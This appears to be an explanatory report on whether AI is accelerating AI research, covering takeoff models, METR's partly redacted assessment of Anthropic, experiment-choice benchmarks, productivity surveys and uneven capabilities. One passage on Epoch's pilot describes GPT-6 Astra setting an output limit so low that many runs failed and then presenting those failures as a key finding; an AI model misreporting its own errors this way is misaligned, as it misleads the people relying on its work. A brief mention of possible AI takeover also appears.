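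The results also depended on how much compute human-level AI would need in total. Cutting Davidson's median requirement by a factor of 100,000 raised the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year from about 25 to 40 per cent. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), more recent data on compute and algorithms moves that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

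### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published a model in December 2025 that divides the automation of AI research into three stages: coding, research taste, and a period in which AI improves itself without human help.

Stage 1 ends with the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The 2025 version estimates when an AC will arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizon measurements to a guess at the horizon an AC would need. It adjusts that trend because growth in compute may slow, AI may speed up research, and each doubling of the horizon may be easier than the last.

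In stage 2, AI acquires *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. An AC can write the code for an experiment very quickly but may pick the wrong experiment. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI so capable that a company would rather use AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. This stage goes faster if AI already has fairly good taste when coding becomes fully automated, and slower if experiments have to wait for compute.

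Stage 3 runs from the SAR to superintelligence. By then, faster coding adds less and less because the company has limited compute for experiments, but researchers can still learn more from each experiment. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity". Its condition is a version of λ > β in which better choices of experiment replace the extra researchers in the simple equation.

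The simulations range from a takeoff of a few months to a loop that stalls until the company gets more chips. With Eli Lifland's settings, the chance of going from AC to superintelligence is 26 per cent within one year and 43 per cent within three. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 per cent, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised the model that August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Because it is unclear what time horizon an AC would have, they added two other ways to estimate when one will arrive, based on AI companies' revenue and on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simplified version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the level needed for an AC at 20, and assumed that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. That quantity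 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The next revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, much more than their model had predicted. In the simulations that matched this figure, the median date for an SAR was February 2027. Requiring the simulations to match a lower estimate for May as well gave a later date. All six authors now expect an SAR in 2027 if developers don't deliberately slow down.

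That forecast doesn't depend on an explosion. Lifland and colleagues also extended the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation, and still got July or September 2027. The feedback loop matters more for what happens afterwards.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour uplift

A company can double its rate of AI progress only if AI makes its researchers much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates the required speedup, starting from METR's estimate.

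AI capabilities grow because researchers improve algorithms and companies train models with more compute, but compute growth has not sped up in the same way. If algorithms used to supply half of the growth in effective compute, they must now improve three times as fast for total growth to be twice as fast, since half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. If they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI.

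Better algorithms also take both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, so progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute for experiments. If compute stays fixed, doubling or tripling progress then requires four to nine times as much labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Companies used to offset the growing difficulty by hiring people and buying chips, but their staff and chip supplies aren't growing fast enough to do that at the new pace. AI must therefore help more and more just to keep progress at double its old rate. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, the *labour uplift* (how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it) would be roughly ten.

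A tenfold uplift would give every researcher the equivalent of ten days for each day that passed outside the company. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate some work.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which fits, but workers can misjudge how much AI helps them. In August, Kokotajlo estimated only a twofold uplift for coding, the part of research that AI helps with most. Either the uplift rose remarkably quickly in three months or at least one figure is far wrong. Cotra's result also depends heavily on weighting labour and experiments equally. A two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms would need an initial uplift of only 2.7 to 4.8 if labour had a weight of 70 per cent, but 10 to 39 if it had a weight of 30 per cent.

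### Scarce compute for experiments

Automated researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a software intelligence explosion by definition adds no chips. Whether this shortage stops the explosion depends on how well more thinking can replace more experiments, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows but compute for experiments doesn't, if the two start out equally important.

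| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

If σ is below 1, adding AI researchers can speed up research only up to a limit, even if their number is infinite. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then also produce an explosion.

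If σ equals 1, an explosion is possible but harder to reach, because λ is multiplied by labour's share of research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an equation of this kind for technology as a whole, with a labour share of 0.7 taken from American spending on research and development. With that share, the 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for λ−β in the example above becomes (0.7 × 0.8) − 0.3 = 0.26, and the doublings take about 36 months instead of 20.

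Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per employee, compute and employees are good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58.

They then considered that progress may depend on the number of experiments run at close to the size of the latest models. Those models kept growing, so each such experiment became more expensive even as compute got cheaper. This version gave a σ of about zero, meaning that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

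The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is better. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which undermines the second estimate in particular.

Those who expect an explosion reply that researchers can learn more from the compute they have. They can test ideas at small scale, design experiments more carefully, or move to research that needs less compute. But small tests may miss algorithms that help only in large training runs. Forethought gives the transformer, the design behind modern language models, as an example.

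METR's measurement is some evidence against a severe shortage. With a σ of 0.5 and the equal weighting in the table, adding labour could at most double the rate of algorithmic progress, but Cotra infers that the rate has risen two- to threefold. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a summary of the assessment, METR's researchers found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Neither point rules out a limit at higher rates of progress.

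### Tasks that resist automation

The tasks that AI can't do could also limit how fast research goes. If people must still do a tenth of the work, and every project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, research can go at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the other nine-tenths. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

The simple growth equation wrongly treats many weak researchers as equivalent to one strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates *efficiency* (how much work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can do) from *capability* (the share of tasks it can do at all), and both must improve fast enough for an explosion.

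Full automation is not necessary in this model, as long as the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking quickly. The maximum speed of research depends on how well progress on some tasks can make up for a lack of it on others. With Tadepalli's central value for this, research could go up to about 370 times as fast with people doing 10 per cent of the tasks, compared with ten times if tasks can't make up for each other at all.

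Tadepalli estimates how quickly the human share is shrinking by combining the growth of METR's time horizon with the lengths of METR's tasks. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. On the same scale as r, where the threshold is 1, the ratio is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both ratios exceed 1 in 49 per cent of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency has the lower ratio in 80 per cent of simulations, so by this estimate it is a more likely obstacle than tasks that resist automation.

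The estimate assumes that a task is hard for AI only if it takes people a long time. Choosing which research programme to start may take an experienced scientist an hour and still be among the last tasks that AI masters. If so, the time horizon could double several more times without removing this bottleneck. The model also omits compute for experiments.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also include feedback from the rest of the economy, in which better AI raises output and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth that becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, though sceptics doubt that it will.

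### Limits to efficiency

Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the growth equation must eventually fail. If the limit is distant, its exact level hardly affects when the explosion happens, although it greatly affects how capable AI is at the end. In the example with λ−β = 0.5, software becomes a thousand times better in 19.8 months and a million times better in 20.5.

A nearby limit could prevent the explosion altogether. As easy gains run out, β may rise above λ, and the loop would then stop accelerating progress well before AI reached the limit.

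Researchers have tried to estimate how much further AI could progress by comparing it with the human brain. One estimate uses Chinchilla scaling, a rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of its training data. It implies that an ideal brain that learned for a million years could be the size of a honeybee's. Tillman doubts this estimate, and the rule comes from models that are very different from such a brain.

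### Long training runs

Many algorithmic improvements help only after a company has trained a new model with them. If training takes three months, AI researchers must wait at least that long to benefit, however quickly they find the improvements. In the example, the third doubling of software takes three months and the sixth takes about one, so training would become the bottleneck within a little over a year. When Lifland and colleagues added training runs to their model in August 2026, its estimated probability of very fast takeoffs fell.

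Companies could shorten their training runs. On the same chips, a run that lasts a quarter as long uses a quarter of the compute, which cancels two doublings of software efficiency. That sets a company back a year when efficiency doubles every six months, but only two months when it doubles every month. Training time is therefore more likely to slow an explosion than to stop it.

Some work, such as training, takes time no matter how many researchers a company has. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of today's engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test each change before they know what to try next. Under the standard equation, they could, because enough research effort can produce any rate of progress.

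Trammell adds the tools and methods that let researchers divide up their work. If these improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than effort grows but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve more slowly than the technology, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

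AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their results. That could bring a large one-off gain, but further gains might not follow. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring when extra agents stop helping.

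## Whether AI research is already accelerating

If AI has begun to speed up AI research, a company's models should be improving faster than they used to. METR looked for this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they did not ask to use those models.

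Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

### The index behind the estimate

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure designed by the research group Epoch AI that gives higher scores to models that pass harder tests. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives the average gain as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since, nearly double the earlier pace.

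| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how hard the tests are | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row matters more because points on the index have no natural unit. Suppose one model solves 60 per cent of a set of tasks and its successor solves 90 per cent. The successor may be only slightly better if the extra tasks are slightly harder than the others, but it must be far better if they are much harder. Brinsa reports that most of METR's alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, and at the low end of the range there is hardly any acceleration. Anthropic's tests are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already get almost everything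 right, which leaves little room to measure further gains.

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, which would make the later rise look larger than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow for a period before late 2025, so comparing later progress with that period exaggerates the speedup.

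A well-specified task has a stated goal and a result that someone can check, such as making a program pass a set of tests. Most of the tests in the index use tasks of this kind. Much of a researcher's work can't be checked this way, including deciding to abandon a project or suspecting that a good result comes from a mistake in the data. Developers can also train models directly on tasks with checkable answers, so progress on those tasks may well be faster than progress elsewhere. METR calls the link between its figures and broader real-world ability uncertain.

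### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Anthropic could have sped up by buying more chips, hiring more people, or finding better data, without much help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks other non-AI factors probably had a large influence in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 means that AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. The same share would give about 1.2 times for an overall pace of 1.3, and 2.6 times for an overall pace of 3.

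AI accounts for a growing share of progress. For the overall pace to have stayed steady since October 2025, the contribution from other causes must have shrunk by exactly as much as AI's grew. It seems more likely that progress sped up during the year, in which case the current pace is higher than the average of 1.9. The public data cover too few models to tell whether it did.

One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it was due to AI. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

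### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose any removals. METR writes that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and, according to 凤凰网, the specific evidence for ruling out training compute.

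Readers can therefore see why the index is consistent with anything from 1.1 to 2.9, but can't check why METR settled on about 2 or attributed most of the rise to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, infers in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

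Trust in the result depends partly on METR's independence. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

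An earlier case shows that a company's public account can leave out important details. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

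### Whether AI can choose good experiments

AI that writes code faster will help less and less if it wastes scarce chips on bad experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well 20 models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks. It keeps those tasks secret but describes a similar one that was not used. The goal is to pick 500 million tokens (words and parts of words) of web text in nine languages, from a pool ten times as large, so that a small model trained on them predicts good text as well as possible.

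The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second AI, the same one in every attempt, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The first model then decides what to try next. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient as that human baseline, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It could typically use about 17 hours of computing to match a result that took an expert 40. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

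The quality of the final result, however, has doubled about every 15 months throughout, without accelerating. The two trends are compatible because extra compute brings diminishing gains. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 0.1 to a score, and an expert finishes on 1.0. A model that finishes on 1.1 with the same compute would have matched the expert's final score with half of it, so a 10 per cent better result makes the model twice as efficient. Efficiency is the right measure if chips limit research. The slower trend is more relevant if companies need results that no amount of current research would produce.

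The tasks were also easier to judge than real research, because participants could check their progress against a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They found no truly new components in a sample of 540 final submissions. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks may give little reason to invent anything. The models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation.

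*TasteVal* gives the models a problem to solve, so it doesn't test whether they can choose problems worth solving. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing that. AI agents that had seen only research published up to 2025 wrote proposals, which the researchers compared with what scientists published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far behind it on concrete approaches.

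### What researchers report about their own speed

Anthropic's staff have given rapidly rising estimates of how much AI helps them. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the median estimate was a factor of two in February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, and that the average was four with the next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. By October it was about 12, in informal Slack polls where staff voted with emoji. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

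The numbers are hard to interpret partly because people mean different things by them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines a fourfold gain as one where Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The author considers a gain that large very unlikely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, estimated the true figure for Mythos at about 1.6, which Todd calculates would speed up overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.2.

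AI can also increase the speed of work more than its value. For example, someone who can make a chart in a minute may make dozens that nobody needs. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The March 2025 figure depends on their memory of a year earlier.

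METR also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in a risk report on Opus 4.6, saying that the sample was too small, the questions were badly framed and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, although it agreed from other evidence that the risk was very low. Anthropic used the survey to argue that its AI could not yet automate research, but the same faults would weaken a survey that found a large speed-up.

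Controlled trials are better evidence, but they have become hard to run. METR's first trial found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source programmers by 20 per cent in early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why a second trial did not produce a reliable result. Many programmers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would tend to underestimate AI's effect.

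Anthropic reports that its engineers added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put the figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that researchers' output had more than doubled, though others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs for the same job.

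Together, the surveys and the code figures make some speed-up likely, but they can't distinguish a factor of two from a factor of ten.

### From the assessment to forecasts

METR's finding surprised the AI Futures Project. In August, even its most aggressive forecast had put the chance of AI speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November at under 4 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues published several new ways to estimate the date:

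| Method | Estimated date of an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Assume that self-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
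| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they may give dates that are too late. The mid-2028 date could also be too early, because it relies on researchers' own reports. In the fourth row, the December date assumes those reports are accurate, while the July date assumes there was no meaningful automation a year ago and all the speed-up came since.

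The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it looks, because most of them rely on Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it, and an error in either would shift several dates at once. The February date also comes from a small and unusual minority of simulations, and such an unlikely result may be a sign that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no strong conclusion. In the typical surviving simulation, AI's research taste already matched that of a median researcher in September 2026. *TasteVal* makes that plausible for designing experiments, but *IdeaTaste* makes it doubtful for choosing what to work on.

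*TasteVal* is also a more independent source for the forecasts, since it doesn't use METR's finding. Jaffe and Sherburn put the rate of improvement they found into Kokotajlo's August version of the model. This raised the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51 to 88 per cent and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the parts of research taste they did not measure improve just as quickly.

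The overall forecast of an SAR in 2027 holds only if nobody substantially and deliberately slows development down. If no SAR appears in 2027 because companies agreed to a long pause, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong, but it will have failed if development went ahead and was held back by a shortage of chips or ideas. The paper favours an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and so would prefer that the condition not be met. It also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

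Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, long associated with the argument that takeoff will be smooth, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and calls for a pause.

### A lasting acceleration or a one-off rise

One fast year doesn't show that the next will be fast. Suppose that an index used to gain 15 points a year and has just gained 30. In this invented example, three different futures fit the record so far:

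| What happened | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-off rise | 15 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| A lasting change of pace | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A strengthening feedback loop | 15 | 30 | 42 | 60 |

Developers can produce a one-off rise in several ways, most simply by training an unusually large model, which brings forward gains that would otherwise have come later. Mythos, which cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, brought about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. In May, Todd thought the model's size might explain much of this jump. He also considered it plausible that it was a fluke, or that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals.

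A new training method can have a similar effect. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that the fast growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) took up a sizeable share of compute. A company that uses 2 per cent of its compute on a method can easily increase that tenfold. Once the share reaches 50 per cent, it can at most double, and after that the compute used for the method can grow only as fast as the company's total compute.

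The evidence since May makes a purely one-off rise less likely. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. Anthropic's newer internal models don't fit that pattern, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR's finding on training compute also counts against the large-model explanation, although the evidence behind that finding is redacted. A hiring surge could still explain the rise, but its effect would fade unless the company kept hiring at the same rate.

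Models from the next year would provide the most direct test, but other evidence could arrive sooner. If AI is the main cause, other companies with equally good AI should speed up too, whereas a burst of hiring or catching up at Anthropic would not change their pace. A speedup caused mainly by AI should also be largest in the stages of Anthropic's model development where AI helps most, but METR published no figures for separate stages.

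Another useful measure is the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. If that amount falls faster each year, better algorithms are contributing more, however large the newest models are. AI companies could publish the yearly change as a ratio without revealing how they achieved it.

Todd also suggests watching the price of compute. The price of renting a chip normally falls by about 30 per cent a year, but it rose by 30 per cent in the four months before Todd wrote. A continued rise would be consistent with each chip being able to run increasingly valuable AI researchers, but also with strong customer demand for ordinary coding tools, so the price is useful only alongside measures of research itself.

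## Uneven progress: why some domains run ahead

METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast covers only well-specified tasks. If AI is improving more slowly at other work, its abilities are becoming more uneven. Researchers call this unevenness *jaggedness*, and they need a separate score for each domain to describe it.

### Levels, rates and reliability

A system has uneven levels of ability if, at a given time, it is much better at one kind of work than another. It has uneven rates of improvement if one ability is growing faster than another. It can also be unreliable within a single domain, succeeding at a hard task and then failing an easier one.

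Suppose an AI scores 80 in programming and 40 in biology. If both scores rise by 5 points a year, the rates of progress are equal but the 40-point gap never closes. If biology instead rises by 15 points a year while programming still rises by 5, biology catches up in four years. An employer would also need to know how the AI's programming failures are distributed. If it always succeeds at four kinds of task and always fails at a fifth, the employer can give the fifth kind to a person. If it fails one attempt in five at every kind of task, someone has to check all its work.

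Real systems show all of these patterns. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two points more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but was three points behind on software engineering tests alone (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Some abilities also grow very quickly. In six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that systems able to answer expert-level science questions still had trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from basic errors in long tasks.

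### What makes a domain run ahead

Developers can train AI most easily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each of a model's many attempts. A program can score millions of attempts at code or formal proofs, but developers can use far fewer attempts when an experienced scientist has to read each one. The recent run of solved mathematics problems fits this explanation. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but that most tests leave out the rest of AI research.

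The amount of available data also differs greatly between domains. Programmers have published vast amounts of code, along with its revisions and their arguments about it. Far less text describes how technicians rescue failing experiments or why companies drop products. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, suggests that developers may get around a shortage of data by training AI on its own interactions with simulations and the real world. This is easiest for games and software, where a computer can generate new experience very quickly.

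Developers also choose which domains to focus on. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the best models pay for themselves. Their benchmark covers eleven domains, including chip design, finance and cybersecurity, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores only 12 per cent, so models have much room to improve even in favoured domains. AI companies have another reason to favour programming, because better programming speeds up their own research.

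Some work needs physical experiments. A program returns its result in seconds, but a cell culture takes days and a crop trial takes a season. An AI that learns from such work gets far fewer chances to correct itself, and each experiment costs more.

Long tasks make small weaknesses much more serious. If an AI gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it will complete 82 per cent of 20-step tasks but only 37 per cent of 100-step tasks. Vague goals make this worse. An AI asked to "find out why customers are leaving" has to decide what would count as an answer, and it may become clear only months later that it decided wrongly. By then it is hard to tell which step was at fault, so there is little to train on.

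These causes are hard to separate because software has nearly every advantage: automatic tests, abundant data, commercial demand and no need for a laboratory. Evidence that AI is good at software therefore supports each explanation about equally. Differences in progress within software and AI research are more informative.

### Measurements on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates how often AI agents complete, without human help, the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded an estimated 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

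Automatic checking can't easily explain that difference, since a computer can test whether such code works and how fast it is. A more likely reason is that the code has to fit into a large system whose parts interact, whereas monitoring means watching for signs of trouble. The tasks may also differ in length. Success falls as tasks get longer, though it has risen at both of these lengths:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
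|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The gap between the two rows was 10 percentage points in March and 11 in October, so unevenness hardly changed by that measure. But the success rate on the longer tasks rose from 57 to 76 per cent of the rate on the shorter ones, so unevenness fell in relative terms. Anyone who claims that AI is becoming more or less jagged therefore needs to specify the measure.

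OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learned which tasks agents handle well and delegated more of those, measured success would rise without any improvement in the models. The figures would understate improvement if growing confidence led researchers to delegate harder tasks. The company also cannot always tell whether an attempt worked. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify outcomes and left out the uncertain ones. Tasks with vague goals are probably the most likely to have uncertain outcomes, so the September figures may overstate the agents' success. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison.

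*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) covers a wider range of work, with 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. Evaluators judge whether an agent's finished work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

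People judge these projects, so that sixteenfold rise in thirteen months counts against a simple rule that AI improves only where a computer can check the answer. The rise doesn't show how even the improvement was across fields. Fable 5.2 could have the same total by succeeding at nearly all projects in some fields and none in others, or at about two-fifths in each.

In October, Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and marked the results by the standards it applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that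 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are nearly tied on Epoch's capability index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

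Fable 5.2 passes two-fifths of freelance projects but none of Epoch's tasks. The two tests cover different work and apply different standards. A freelance project passes if it is at least as good as one professional's version, while an Epoch task passes only if Epoch could use the result without revision. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. A test that drops the tasks AI has mastered will make AI look weak, however many jobs it has taken over.

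*Shadow evaluations* are a stricter test of open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, AI agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished research papers, and each paper's authors graded the result. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute for each paper. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. Still, the result shows a large gap between engineering skill and the ability to answer open research questions, which a single "AI research" score would combine.

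### Whether unevenness depends on comparing AI with people

Some of AI's unevenness comes from measuring it against human ability, which is just as uneven by other standards. Evolution equipped people to see and handle objects, but most of them struggle to multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, which a pocket calculator does easily. People find it strange that AI can prove a theorem but miscount the objects in a photograph because counting is easy for them. The word "simple" in a list of AI's failures usually means simple for a person.

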